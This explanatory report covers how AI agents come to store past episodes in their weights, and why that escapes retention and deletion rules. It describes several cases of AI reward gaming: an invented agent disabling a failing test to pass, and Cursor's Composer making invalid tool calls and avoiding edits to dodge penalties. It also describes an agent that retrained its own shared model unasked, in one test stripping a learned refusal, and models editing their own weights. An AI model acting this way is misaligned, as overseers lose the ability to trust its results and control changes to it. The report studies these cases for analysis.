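# Parametric memory in AI agents trained on their own past, and what retention rules could mean for it

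## Agents, their records and retention rules

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a code editor, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Agents that carry information from one task to the next mostly do so with notes, which are text that a program saves in a database and later adds to the model's input. Organisations can apply retention rules to these notes, keeping them for a set time and then deleting them, as banks do with files. Developers can also train an agent on the records of its own past work. Training changes the numbers inside the model, called parameters, so past work continues to affect the agent's behaviour without a note that anyone could date, trace or delete. Researchers call this parametric memory.

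### From a record to a change in the model

The model in an agent only produces text. A program called the harness carries out the tool calls that the model writes and feeds the results back to it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide to testing, treats the agent as the harness and the model working together. An episode is one run of an agent on one task or conversation.

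A trajectory is the full record of an episode: the instructions, every tool call and its result, and how the episode ended. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent writes in this record from the actual state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Because a trajectory includes whatever the tools returned, it can also contain information nobody meant to collect, such as a customer's details in a bug report.

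A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its outputs. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. When someone tells a chatbot where they live, the sentence goes into the model's input and perhaps into a separate store. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a study of deletion from chatbot histories, Ohrimenko (2026) stresses that the conversation does not alter the weights.

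Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far fewer examples. A program runs the model on an example, measures the error, and works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error. It then changes each weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process with the next example.

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example contains the answer. The training program raises the probability that the model assigns to the recorded text, word by word. If the text is a trajectory, the model becomes more likely to do what the recorded agent did.

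Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of correct answers. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score, called a reward, and the training program makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding agents, the grader is often a set of automated software tests. The reward applies to the whole attempt, so if the agent passed by taking a bad shortcut, training strengthens the shortcut too.

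### Notes and weights

External memory is a list of items with addresses. In Google's Memory Bank, a commercial memory store for agents, each memory is a short statement with its own resource name, a path ending in something like "memories/789". Google Cloud's manual page *Memory revisions* shows how a developer can use that name to fetch, change or delete one memory without changing the others. A memory affects the agent only when the harness retrieves it and places it in the model's input.

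Parametric memory has no such list. *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey of memory in language models by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), defines "implicit" memory as information embedded in a model's parameters and compares it to the slow, distributed storage of the brain's neocortex. Researchers are still working out where a given fact is stored. One line of work places facts mainly in the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. Another gives more importance to attention, which moves information between words. Some studies have found individual neurons that matter for particular facts, and one group built a detector for neurons linked to private information, so facts are not spread evenly across the network. But Jia and colleagues also report a hypothesis that unrelated facts share the same storage space. If that is right, the neurons that matter for one fact may also help store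 others.

In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) asks, "where exactly in the weights is the user's birthday stored?" The survey lists three drawbacks of parametric memory. It is hard to audit, it is hard to delete from, and updating it takes more training for each new fact. According to the survey, these drawbacks are why most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect.

But agents also have a reason to keep memory in weights, because rereading a text store on every turn takes compute. *Route to Remember* (2026) shows that a user's memory can be stored in weights instead. The trained model did well on recent material, but it lost facts as they aged and could not tell when a fact had never been recorded, which a text store handles easily. The paper recommends using both, with recurring or widely shared knowledge in the weights and a text store for what is recent or missing.

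Adapters fall somewhere between stored records and a base model's weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer attaches to an unchanged base model. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes this kind of storage as modular and reversible. The adapter is a file with a name and a date, and someone can remove it, but the individual facts inside it aren't named or dated.

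### What a retention rule does to a note

A retention rule can limit what an agent may store, set an end date for keeping it, require a record of where each item came from, and give someone the right to have an item erased. In an invented example, a company runs a software maintenance agent. On Monday 1 June, the agent reads a customer's home address in a bug report. On Tuesday, a test keeps failing, so the agent disables it, the remaining tests pass, and the agent receives a reward. On Wednesday, after several failed attempts, it learns the order in which the parts of a project must be built. The address is a fact, disabling the test is a habit, and knowing the build order is a skill. Under the company's rule, everything expires after 30 days.

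If the agent keeps notes, its memory on Wednesday evening is a small table.

| Note | Saved | Source | Text | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 June | Monday's episode | The customer lives at 14 Mill Lane | 1 July |
| 2 | 2 June | Tuesday's episode | Disabled the failing payment test; the rest passed | 2 July |
| 3 | 3 June | Wednesday's episode | Build the database first, then the server, then the website | 3 July |

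A limit applies before a note reaches the table. The program checks each candidate note against a list of permitted topics and saves it only if its topic is on the list. If the company had left addresses off the list, the program would not have saved note 1. Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank* calls this control "memory topics". The default topics are personal information, preferences, key details of the conversation, and whatever the user explicitly asks the agent to remember. An operator can write other topics, but these go into the prompt of the language model that extracts the notes, so the limit's strictness depends on how that model interprets the descriptions.

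An end date can be enforced with a column in the table and a nightly job that runs `DELETE FROM notes WHERE expires <= today`. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* calls this setting a "time to live" and can apply it to new memories automatically. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that sensitive content can pile up indefinitely without automatic expiry or a way for users to delete it. Age is a crude measure of what is worth keeping. Orogat (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, describes a store that drops a project deadline but keeps a remark about lunch preferences. This matters less for a privacy rule, which is concerned with the age of the record, than for an agent trying to be useful.

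The source column records where each note came from. `SELECT id FROM notes WHERE source = 'Monday'` returns note 1, and the source value in note 1 identifies Monday's trajectory. Memory Bank lets a developer label each saved version of a memory with its data source and filter by that label. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey comparing memory in brains and in agents, lists precise tracking of origin as one advantage of external stores over weights.

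Erasing a note on request takes one more line, `DELETE FROM notes WHERE id = 1`. In Memory Bank, a request for a deleted memory returns "404 Not Found", but its earlier versions remain recoverable for up to 48 hours in case someone deleted it by mistake.

### Thirty days later

The nightly job deletes the address on 1 July, the note about the test on 2 July, and the build order on 3 July. After that, the harness has nothing to put back into the model's input. Some evidence suggests that editing an agent's notes changes its behavior. The security survey describes a test in which a user makes a claim in one session and the agent answers questions in a new one. When the experimenters edited the stored notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

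The company also loses the build order, which it would probably have preferred to keep. With notes, it can easily fix this by entering a later date in row 3. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping records of events, general facts and reusable procedures in separate parts of the store, and a company that did this could give each part its own retention period.

Notes can keep information past its deletion date, because agents write notes from other notes. Suppose the agent saves a summary of its week on Friday 5 June, and the summary mentions the address. The summary expires on 5 July, four days after the rule should have removed the address. If the agent copies the address from each week's summary into the next, the address gets a new expiry date every Friday and is never deleted. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) measured this kind of copying by planting 35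 secrets in conversations and having a small language model write the memories. The model copied the exact secret into a derived memory in 14 cases, and its topic in 22. Ohrimenko found something similar in commercial chatbots. In a sample conversation on Gemini, a user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but later replies still indirectly revealed the city.

Both papers address this by tracking what was in the model's input when it wrote each reply or memory. In Ohrimenko's method, deleting a message also deletes every reply written with it in the input, every reply written with one of those replies in the input, and so on. *Forget the Lineage* encrypts each memory with a key derived from the keys of everything the model saw while writing it, so destroying one source key makes every memory that depends on it, directly or indirectly, unreadable. An attacker with every file and the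 current keys recovered all 35 forgotten secrets after ordinary deletion and none after deletion by this method.

The drawback is lost memory. If a memory draws on *f* earlier messages and users erase a random share *p* of messages, the memory survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. With ten sources and a 5% erasure rate, the probability is roughly 60%. This loss is serious for some uses, but the company can calculate it in advance, and the erasure procedure is definite.

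Suppose the company had kept no notes and had instead trained the agent on the three trajectories on the evening of Thursday 4 June. On 1 July the nightly job runs as before and deletes Monday's trajectory, if the company stored it. Two nights later all three trajectories are gone. The deletions leave the weights unchanged and destroy the company's own evidence of what the model learned from.

A simplified calculation shows why there is no row to find. Say the training program takes one step on all three episodes together. For each weight it computes three slopes, *a* from Monday, *b* from Tuesday and *c* from Wednesday, and then sets

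new weight = old weight − *η* × (*a* + *b* + *c*) / 3,

where *η* is the size of the step. The model keeps only the result. If a weight has gone from 0.4120 to 0.4117, endlessly many combinations of *a*, *b* and *c* would have produced the same change, and nothing in the number 0.4117 records which of them did. Real training repeats this over many steps and usually over thousands of episodes.

The three episodes also affect the model differently. The model might reproduce the address, but only a test could show whether it does. The build order may show up only as fewer failed builds. The habit was a sentence in the notes, and an engineer reading the table on Tuesday evening could have deleted it and turned the test back on. In the weights, it is a somewhat higher probability of disabling any test that fails, perhaps even in projects unrelated to payments, and no sentence describes it. The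 company would be unlikely to want to wait 30 days to remove it.

For memory in weights, *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy audit of commercial agents, replaces the nightly job with unlearning or parameter editing. Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, and parameter editing aims to change one association. Du calls unlearning "still immature". The company has one exact remedy if it saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from before Thursday's training. Restoring that copy on 1 July would remove the address on time, but it would also remove the build order two days early, along with everything else the agent had learned from training since 4 June.

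## How an agent's episodes become weight updates

The company in the example trained its agent once, on an evening it chose, with three trajectories it had picked. An agent can also train its own small adapter in the middle of a task, and a software company can train one shared model on its customers' sessions several times a day. An agent with access to training tools can retrain the model it runs on without being asked. The possible effects of a retention rule depend on whose episodes went into the weights, how long they affect the model, and whether the original text still exists after training.

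### Training an adapter in the middle of a task

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task soon produces more than that. Most agents summarise the older text or move it to a store they can search. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, built a system called TMEM, in which the agent trains on the text instead. They tested it with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about four and eight billion weights.

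Suppose the maintenance agent had run on TMEM on Monday 1 June. It starts the day with an adapter that has no effect yet. As it works, the harness adds each action and tool result to the working text, including the bug report with the customer's address. When the text passes a set length, the harness adds an instruction to write question-and-answer pairs based on the session. One pair might be "Where does the customer who reported the bug live?" and "14 Mill Lane". The harness trains the adapter on the pairs for a few small steps, then clears the working text without keeping a summary. From then on, the agent acts using the base weights plus the adapter. When the text fills up again, the harness repeats the procedure, starting from the current adapter.

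The instruction sets six requirements for the question-answer pairs. For example, answers must be short and come directly from the session, and questions should cover people, places, dates, preferences and plans. None of the requirements excludes personal details, so the agent would be likely to pick facts such as a customer's address.

TMEM's adapter is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large tables of weights. Call one such table *W*. The adapter leaves *W* alone and adds to it the product of two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*:

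weights in use = *W* + *BA*

In Qwen3-4B, the largest tables that TMEM adapts have 9,728 rows and 2,560 columns, or about 25 million numbers. *B* has 9,728 rows and 6 columns, and *A* has 6 rows and 2,560 columns, so together they hold fewer than 74,000 numbers. Each row of *A* picks out one pattern in the layer's input, and the adapter adds the matching column of *B* to the output when that pattern is present.

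Training changes only *B*. For a batch of up to 16 pairs, the training program works out *G*, a table of the same shape as *W* that holds the slope of the error for each weight. It then sets

new *B* = old *B* − *η* × *GA*ᵀ

where *η*, the size of the step, is 0.0005 and *A*ᵀ is *A* with its rows turned into columns. The program goes through the pairs five times. If the agent wrote sixteen pairs or fewer, the whole update takes five steps.

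Ren and colleagues keep *A* fixed because five steps are so few. In an ordinary LoRA, *A* starts out random, and some of the training goes into learning which input patterns matter. TMEM computes *A* from *W* instead. Singular value decomposition splits *W* into patterns ranked by how strongly *W* responds to them, and the six strongest become the rows of *A*. All five steps can then go into training *B*. On LongMemEval-S, a test with 500 questions about long chat histories, this choice of *A* scored 41.24 and a random one scored 38.54. Training *A* as well raised the score only to 41.51, so keeping it fixed saves computation with almost no loss in score.

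Because *B* starts at zero and *A* never changes, the adapter at the end of an episode is a single sum, with one *G* for each step:

*BA* = −*η* × (*G*₁ + *G*₂ + … + *G*ₙ) × *A*ᵀ*A*

If the address, the disabled test and the build order had all come up in one episode, that sum would include all three. This is the problem from Thursday's training on a smaller scale. TMEM adapts only the feed-forward tables in the last four layers. For Qwen3-4B, that is about 528,000 trained numbers, or a file of roughly one megabyte. Each *G* also depends on the earlier ones, because the later slopes are computed on a model that already includes the earlier updates. That updated model also writes the later question-and-answer pairs, so a mistake in the first update could end up in the training data for the second.

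Ren and colleagues also trained the base model beforehand to write better pairs. They used reinforcement learning, with the final task score as the reward for both the pair-writing and the agent's ordinary actions. This added 4.92 points on LongMemEval-S. The model therefore learned to remember whatever raised its score, but the score didn't measure whether it forgot what it should.

### Does the adapter remember anything?

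The LongMemEval-S scores above are F1 scores, which measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, on a scale up to 100. With Qwen3-4B, TMEM scored 41.24, an agent that kept a running summary 36.45, an agent with a searchable store 29.22, and an agent without memory 5.30. TMEM's lead over summaries was wider with Qwen3-8B, at 41.87 to 31.66. On LoCoMo, another set of questions about long conversations, TMEM and the searchable store had nearly the same F1 score with the smaller model (25.72 and 25.66), though TMEM gave more answers that matched exactly. TMEM took 6.55 seconds per LongMemEval-S episode, a little more than summaries and less than half as long as the searchable store.

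The form of the training data mattered a great deal. When Ren and colleagues trained the adapter to predict the raw transcript word by word, the score fell to 10.37, not far above the score with no memory. Training on a free-form summary gave 35.44. A small adapter seems to learn little it can use from going over the record again. The agent first has to turn the record into questions like the ones it will have to answer later. As a result, everything that will be trained into the weights first exists as a short list of readable sentences.

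When the agent writes the pairs, however, its input includes the task, which in these tests is the question it must finally answer. The agent can therefore pick out the information needed to answer it. To see how much this helped, Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, rebuilt TMEM in two versions. In one, the agent wrote its pairs separately for every question. In the other, it wrote them once per conversation, before it knew the questions.

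With Qwen3-4B on LongMemEval-S, the version with access to the question answered 36.4% correctly, and the version without it answered 9.2%. On LoCoMo, they answered 43.3% and 10.0%. Two other base models scored only 3.5% and 9.8% on LongMemEval-S, even with access to the question. Suri and Manocha were promoting a rival system and used a language model to judge the answers, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with TMEM's own. But they scored both versions the same way, so the scoring method is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

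Most of TMEM's advantage, then, seems to come from preparing for a known question. This also makes it compute-heavy as a long-term memory, since rebuilding the adapter for a single LoCoMo question took 315 training steps and 459 seconds. The design makes sense for an agent on a long task, which usually knows what its task is. TMEM as it stands is weak for an agent that has to remember a customer for months, because that agent doesn't know what the customer will ask.

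### Whose memory it is and how long it lasts

TMEM's adapter resets to zero at the start of each episode, so its contents are lost after each task unless someone saves the file. Other systems are designed to keep memory after the task ends.

Suri and Manocha's system, CLAM, keeps one memory for each stream of conversations with a user. A second network, trained once in advance, reads each session and produces the adapter directly, so CLAM doesn't train on the conversations. After each session, this network updates a fixed-size block of numbers, and a gate sets how much of its old content each part of the block keeps and how much it takes from the new session. The network then converts the block into an adapter of about seven megabytes. CLAM also keeps the conversations themselves, cut into pieces of up to 1,800 characters, and adds the five most relevant pieces to the model's input when a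 question comes in.

On LoCoMo with Qwen3-4B, the adapter and the stored text together answered 51.6% of questions correctly, compared with 40.6% for the stored text alone and 22.0% for the adapter alone. The adapter helped most on the 36% of questions for which the search failed to find the right passage, adding 12 to 15 points depending on the base model. On a smaller set of questions, the model with no memory answered only 3.9% correctly, so a company that deleted every stored conversation under a 30-day rule but kept the adapter would still have a system that retained a fair amount of information about the user.

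RPMem, which Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, designed for agents that work with the same person over many sessions, goes further and does without stored text. A separate network turns each session into a block of numbers of fixed size, *q*. The system then mixes *q* into the user's existing memory *h*, using a number *z* between 0 and 1 for each position in the block:

new *h* = *z* × old *h* + (1 − *z*) × *q*

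A second network, the decoder, converts *h* into an adapter for whichever language model the company is using. With 64 sessions in memory, adding another took 0.043 seconds, the memory still occupied about 37 megabytes, and no text from past sessions went into the model's input. On PERMA, a test of how well an agent keeps track of a user's preferences, RPMem answered 85.52% of questions correctly. The same model answered 72.54% correctly when given the full history to read.

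In this formula, each new session multiplies an old session's share by the current *z*, which is how RPMem forgets. If *z* were 0.95 every time, about 5% of the original contribution (0.95⁶⁰) would remain after 60 further sessions, and it would never reach exactly zero. In the trained system, *z* varies with the content. After one update, a session that opened a new topic had a trace 1.31 times as strong as one that added to a familiar topic. After 60 updates, it was 6.64 times as strong. New sessions also weakened older ones on the same subject faster than older ones on other subjects. A memory's chance of surviving therefore depends on its topic and on what came after it, not directly on its date. Accuracy barely fell, from 86.7% straight after the relevant session to 86.5% later on.

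RPMem's memory can carry over to a different language model, though its adapter cannot. Zhao and colleagues replaced the model partway through a user's history, changing only the decoder to match, and the agent went on using and updating the old memory. Accuracy on one part of PERMA was 85.37% after a move from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B and 76.02% after the reverse move. Companies regularly retire language models, and this design lets an agent keep what it has learned about its users when they do.

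PEAM stores skills, whereas CLAM and RPMem store information about people. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested PEAM in the video game Minecraft. PEAM has separate adapters for crafting, gathering and combat, and training one never changes the others. A large language model slowly works out new tasks, a smaller model with the adapters carries out tasks it has already learned, and a store keeps both models' trajectories.

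PEAM also trains on pairs of trajectories in which the agent failed at a task and later succeeded under matching conditions, raising the probability of the successful trajectory relative to the failed one. Wednesday's build order in the maintenance example would make a good pair. The system trains the adapter for a skill's category when the skill's failure rate over its last ten uses shows a statistically significant rise from its earlier rate and the skill ranks high enough on a usefulness score.

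On 11 long tasks, each tried three times, PEAM succeeded in 23 of 33 attempts. Voyager, a well-known Minecraft agent that looks up its skills in a text library, succeeded in 18, only five fewer. The difference in text use was much clearer, with PEAM using about 4,600 tokens (words or parts of words) per task and Voyager 31,200.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidation for Self-Evolving Agents*, kept past work in an even smaller space. Their agent handles a series of tasks in one field, such as database queries. Training produces a handful of learned "prompt tokens", which are strings of numbers that go into the model's input like words but don't correspond to any word. The language model's weights stay fixed. To train the tokens, the program has the model choose an action with many past trajectories in its input, then adjusts the tokens until the model chooses the same action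 with only a few trajectories and the tokens. The agent also writes short plain-text lessons and keeps them in queues, where each new lesson pushes out the oldest.

With a Llama model on database tasks, this agent averaged 65.1% and the best competing memory system 58.4%. With a Qwen model the lead shrank to 0.7 points, although the competing systems ran out of memory when reading 32 trajectories and this one did not. The queue is also a retention rule, which limits lessons by number instead of by date. It applies only to the text, so a lesson can drop out of the queue while the learned tokens still carry the effect of the same episodes.

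| System | Whose episodes it learns from | How long the memory lasts | What happens to the source text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMEM | One agent's, during one task | Until the task ends | The harness clears it after each update |
| CLAM | One user's conversations | Across sessions, with no set end | The system keeps it word for word and searches it |
| RPMem | One user's sessions | Across sessions and changes of model | The system no longer needs it after encoding |
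| PEAM | One agent's attempts, sorted by skill | Across tasks, with no set end | A store keeps the trajectories |
| Self-Consolidation | One agent's tasks in one field | Across tasks, with no set end | Recent lessons stay in queues and older ones drop out |

All five systems store what they learn separately from the base model's weights, so an operator could delete all of it, but only TMEM's memory is designed to expire.

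### One shared model and everyone's sessions

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, trains the weights that all the users of a model share. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion the programmer can accept with a key press. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain), Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion that a programmer accepts or ignores can serve as a training signal.

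The reward is easy to follow in the simplified form that they give. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when *p*, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make suggestions only above that threshold. The version of Tab trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous version, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

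This method is mathematically valid only for suggestions that the current version of the model produced, so old data no longer fits once the weights change. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to its users and watch what they do with it before it can take the next training step. One round took between one and a half and two hours. The method requires frequent training on fresh customer sessions, which can't be put off to a yearly update.

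Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards. The training program uses these to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

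Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up message, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor did not publish the starting rates, so it's hard to judge how much a programmer would notice. The gains do show that training on ordinary customer sessions can improve a strong coding model.

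Had the maintenance agent run on a model like this, its Tuesday episode would have been pooled with everyone else's. A session of 100,000 tokens would make up at most one ten-thousandth of a cycle. Reinforcement learning of this kind also changes the probability of what the model wrote given the customer's files, rather than training it to recite them. But if the agent copies an address from a file into an edit, the address becomes part of what it wrote. A detail from one session is therefore likely to have a faint effect. A habit can have a stronger one, because the same shortcut can be rewarded in thousands of sessions in the same cycle, and each one strengthens it a little.

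Each version also becomes the starting point for the next. At five hours a cycle, up to 144 versions could follow within 30 days. By the time the company's nightly job deleted Tuesday's trajectory on 2 July, the update that used it could be more than a hundred versions old, and every later version would have built on that update.

Cursor found two habits of this sort in Composer, both caused by gaps in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, meaning one the harness couldn't carry out. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

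The other habit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and it learned to avoid a penalty by asking the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is often right when a request is unclear, so no single session would have looked wrong. The habit showed only in the overall figures, where the share of responses containing an edit was falling. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

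Cursor dealt with both habits through later training, and no single session was to blame for either. It could describe them only because someone had found them, one by looking at how the reward treated discarded data and the other from a graph.

Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. If a company with fifty programmers had a model trained on its own sessions, each session would be diluted much less, and the model would come closer to being that company's memory.

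### Training that nobody asked for

Cursor's engineers designed their training system and know when it runs. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security testing company Irregular, describes a case in which the people in charge had not planned any training. The experiment used an open-weights model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, in two roles at once. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same checkpoint.

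This arrangement is natural for a company that hosts its own model. Running one capable model for several purposes is cheaper than running several, and hosting it keeps the company's data on its own machines. The arrangement also means that an agent working on the application can reach its own weights.

The application translated plain requests, such as adding a column to a table, into a query language named kelp. Irregular had invented kelp, so the model couldn't have learned it from the internet. The model scored 0% on a set of test queries. Irregular then told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent could change the application's code, run local tests, use training tools, read the model's weights and deploy a new version. Irregular didn't mention training, weights or deployment in its request.

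The agent traced the wrong answers to the model, fine-tuned it and replaced it. The new weights then served both the application and every later instance of the coding agent. This was reasonable engineering, because the model was the weak point and fine-tuning is a normal way to teach a model a new format. The agent also had permission to use each of the tools involved, but nobody had decided that the model should change.

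Irregular varied the conditions to find out when this happens. Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less often when there was a clear way to fix the problem in the application itself. More capable models proposed it even when neither the task nor the code hinted at training. Agents completed the whole update less reliably than they proposed it, but this lower completion rate is reassuring only while agents remain bad at running training jobs.

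In further tests, Irregular found that such an update can change more than the fault it repairs. In one test, a retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could reproduce it later without access to the original source. In another, the agent's training removed a refusal that the model had learned. Each change reached every service and agent that ran on the shared model, including those with no connection to the original fault.

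For the maintenance company, this would be worse than the Thursday training, which had a date and a list of three trajectories. An agent that retrains its own model chooses its own training data. Unless the company logs these runs separately, the only sign of one may be a new weights file and some lines in the agent's trajectory for that day, and the 30-day rule deletes the trajectory. The company would then have a model containing a secret and no record of the training.

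### Changing weights without training

Training tools made fine-tuning more likely in Irregular's tests. Two papers from November 2026 suggest that even if these tools were taken away, a capable model could still improve itself by editing its weights directly.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave the open 27-billion-weight model Qwen3.5 access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice math problems. The model could write Python code to read and change the weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit. The Python session had no network connection and blocked the calculation of gradients, so the model couldn't use the usual training method.

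In effect the model was examining its own past episodes for a fault. Many of its answers never finished. In one of them it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. To correct this kind of failure, the model could study the internal signals, or hidden states, that it produces while reading a text, and look for a direction that differed between failed and successful answers. A ready-made function then let it weaken that direction in a table of weights *W*:

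new *W* = *W* − *α* × *uu*ᵀ*W*

Here *u* is the direction, written as a column vector of length 1, and *α* is the share to remove. Setting *α* = 0.5 halves the table's output along *u* and leaves its output in all other directions unchanged.

The best edit raised the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. It came from one of eight sessions in which the researchers' program tested each proposed change on reserved problems before the model chose whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five of those sessions. Results varied widely with model size. The 2-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 made no edit, the 4-billion version withdrew everything it tried, and the 9-billion version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues asked the models to make these edits and built the tools for them, so the experiment shows that a model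 can make a useful edit but provides little evidence of how often an agent would try unprompted.

An edit of this kind probably carries less private detail than fine-tuning does. The model reduces its episodes to one or a few directions in its hidden states and is never trained to reproduce any text, so the edit is a poor way to memorise a home address. It is better suited to habits, such as breaking off a repeated sentence. An outsider could also find the edit hard to interpret, because the directions have no labels.

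*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) lets weight edits accumulate. In its system, SelfWrite, a 27-billion-weight Qwen3.8 model answers 500 fresh mathematics problems four times each. The model compares its internal signals on problems it got right and problems it got wrong, then writes a program that constructs a small change to its weights. Eight separate sessions each produce one candidate change. The system tests all eight on a fixed set of 500 hidden problems and merges the best one into the weights if it beats the current model. The changed model then starts the next round.

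Over five rounds, accuracy rose from 73.95% to 76.45% on the hidden problems and from 76.30% to 77.75% on a separate set that played no part in choosing the edits. The smaller gain on the separate set is expected, because the system picked the best of eight candidates by their score on the hidden problems. The bar for a permanent change was also low. The system merged the third edit, which improved the hidden-problem score by 0.10 points, or two more correct answers out of 2,000.

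SelfWrite keeps better records than gradient training. For every accepted edit, it stores the program that built the edit and the resulting change to the weights, so a person can inspect the edit or undo it. For instance, a program may compare 64 wrong answers with 64 right ones in three particular layers. With fine-tuning, the closest equivalent is a list of the training examples, if someone saved it.

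The latest edit is simple to undo, but earlier ones are harder. The system accepted four edits in all. If an operator withdrew the first, perhaps because of a problem with the answers behind it, the other three would remain, and each of those was written by, and tested only on, a model that already had the first edit in its weights.

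## Which facts and habits stay in the weights

A model can remember an episode by retaining a fact that someone can get back out of it, which is the maintenance company's worry about Monday's address. It can also remember an episode by behaving differently, for example by disabling failing tests more often since Tuesday's episode went into its training. The company would check for the address by asking the model for it. To check for the habit, it would have to give the model many new tasks with a failing test and count how often it disables one, then repeat the count with the checkpoint from before Thursday's training, because the older model may have disabled a few tests too.

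A fact that appears only once in the training data seems hard to retrieve from a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning changes habits more readily, including some that the training data never shows.

### Getting a fact back out

Researchers use the term extraction for getting a model to reproduce text it was trained on. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025), a study of LoRA adapters, counts a text as extractable if some opening words make the model very likely to continue with it. A tester can split each training text in two, give the model the first part and compare its continuation with the second. If Monday's trajectory contains the line "The customer lives at 14 Mill Lane", the tester types "The customer lives at" and checks whether the model continues with "14 Mill Lane".

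A correct answer may still be a guess. A model that has never seen the bug report might name the customer's country correctly, just because most of the company's customers live there. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) includes a stricter definition, counterfactual memorisation, which allows for guessing:

memorisation of a record = average score on it of models trained with it − average score on it of models trained without it

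The company could estimate this by repeating Thursday's training several times, with and without Monday's trajectory. It would have to do so before 1 July, when the nightly job deletes that trajectory. Even the simple test gets harder after that date, because a tester who no longer has the address can't recognise it in the model's output.

Results also depend on what counts as a match. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. They gave the 13-billion-weight version only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Developers add that marker in the later stages of training, so the model tended to write questions and answers like those it saw there. For each text it wrote, they searched the training set for the closest match.

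Barbero and colleagues first compared texts character by character, and almost none of the 100,000 was close enough to count as memorised. One of the model's texts had the same equation and the same correct answer as a training question but different wrong options. It scored 0.70, well under the usual threshold of 0.9. They then used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The same pair scored 0.99. They estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of what their method can extract.

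Character matching is still the right test for the address, since 16 Mill Lane is a different house, but not for Wednesday's build order, which the model could describe in many ways. A company that searched only for exact strings could wrongly conclude that the build order was no longer in the weights.

As expected, supervised fine-tuning leaves some training text in a model's weights. It is less obvious that reinforcement learning would, because it never trains the model to write the question. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites earlier work that found minimal evidence of models memorising reinforcement learning data, but adds that few researchers had looked. Barbero and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-weight model that its developers trained by reinforcement learning on public maths problems, wrote out some of those problems word for word.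 For some problems, reinforcement learning had raised the probability of the model writing the question from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, which is still only once in 100,000 attempts. The researchers could not explain how the training has this effect.

These were short problems in a narrow field. OLMo 2 was also more likely to memorise examples that resembled its earlier training data or appeared in several versions. An address that occurs once in a long session is a much less favourable case for memorisation. Adapters seem safer still, since *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* found LoRA fine-tuning highly resistant to extraction even with relaxed criteria for a match. But TMEM's adapter learned little from a raw transcript and far more from questions and answers, so the risk to the address depends on whether a person or program put it into a question and answer before training.

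### When a failed test proves little

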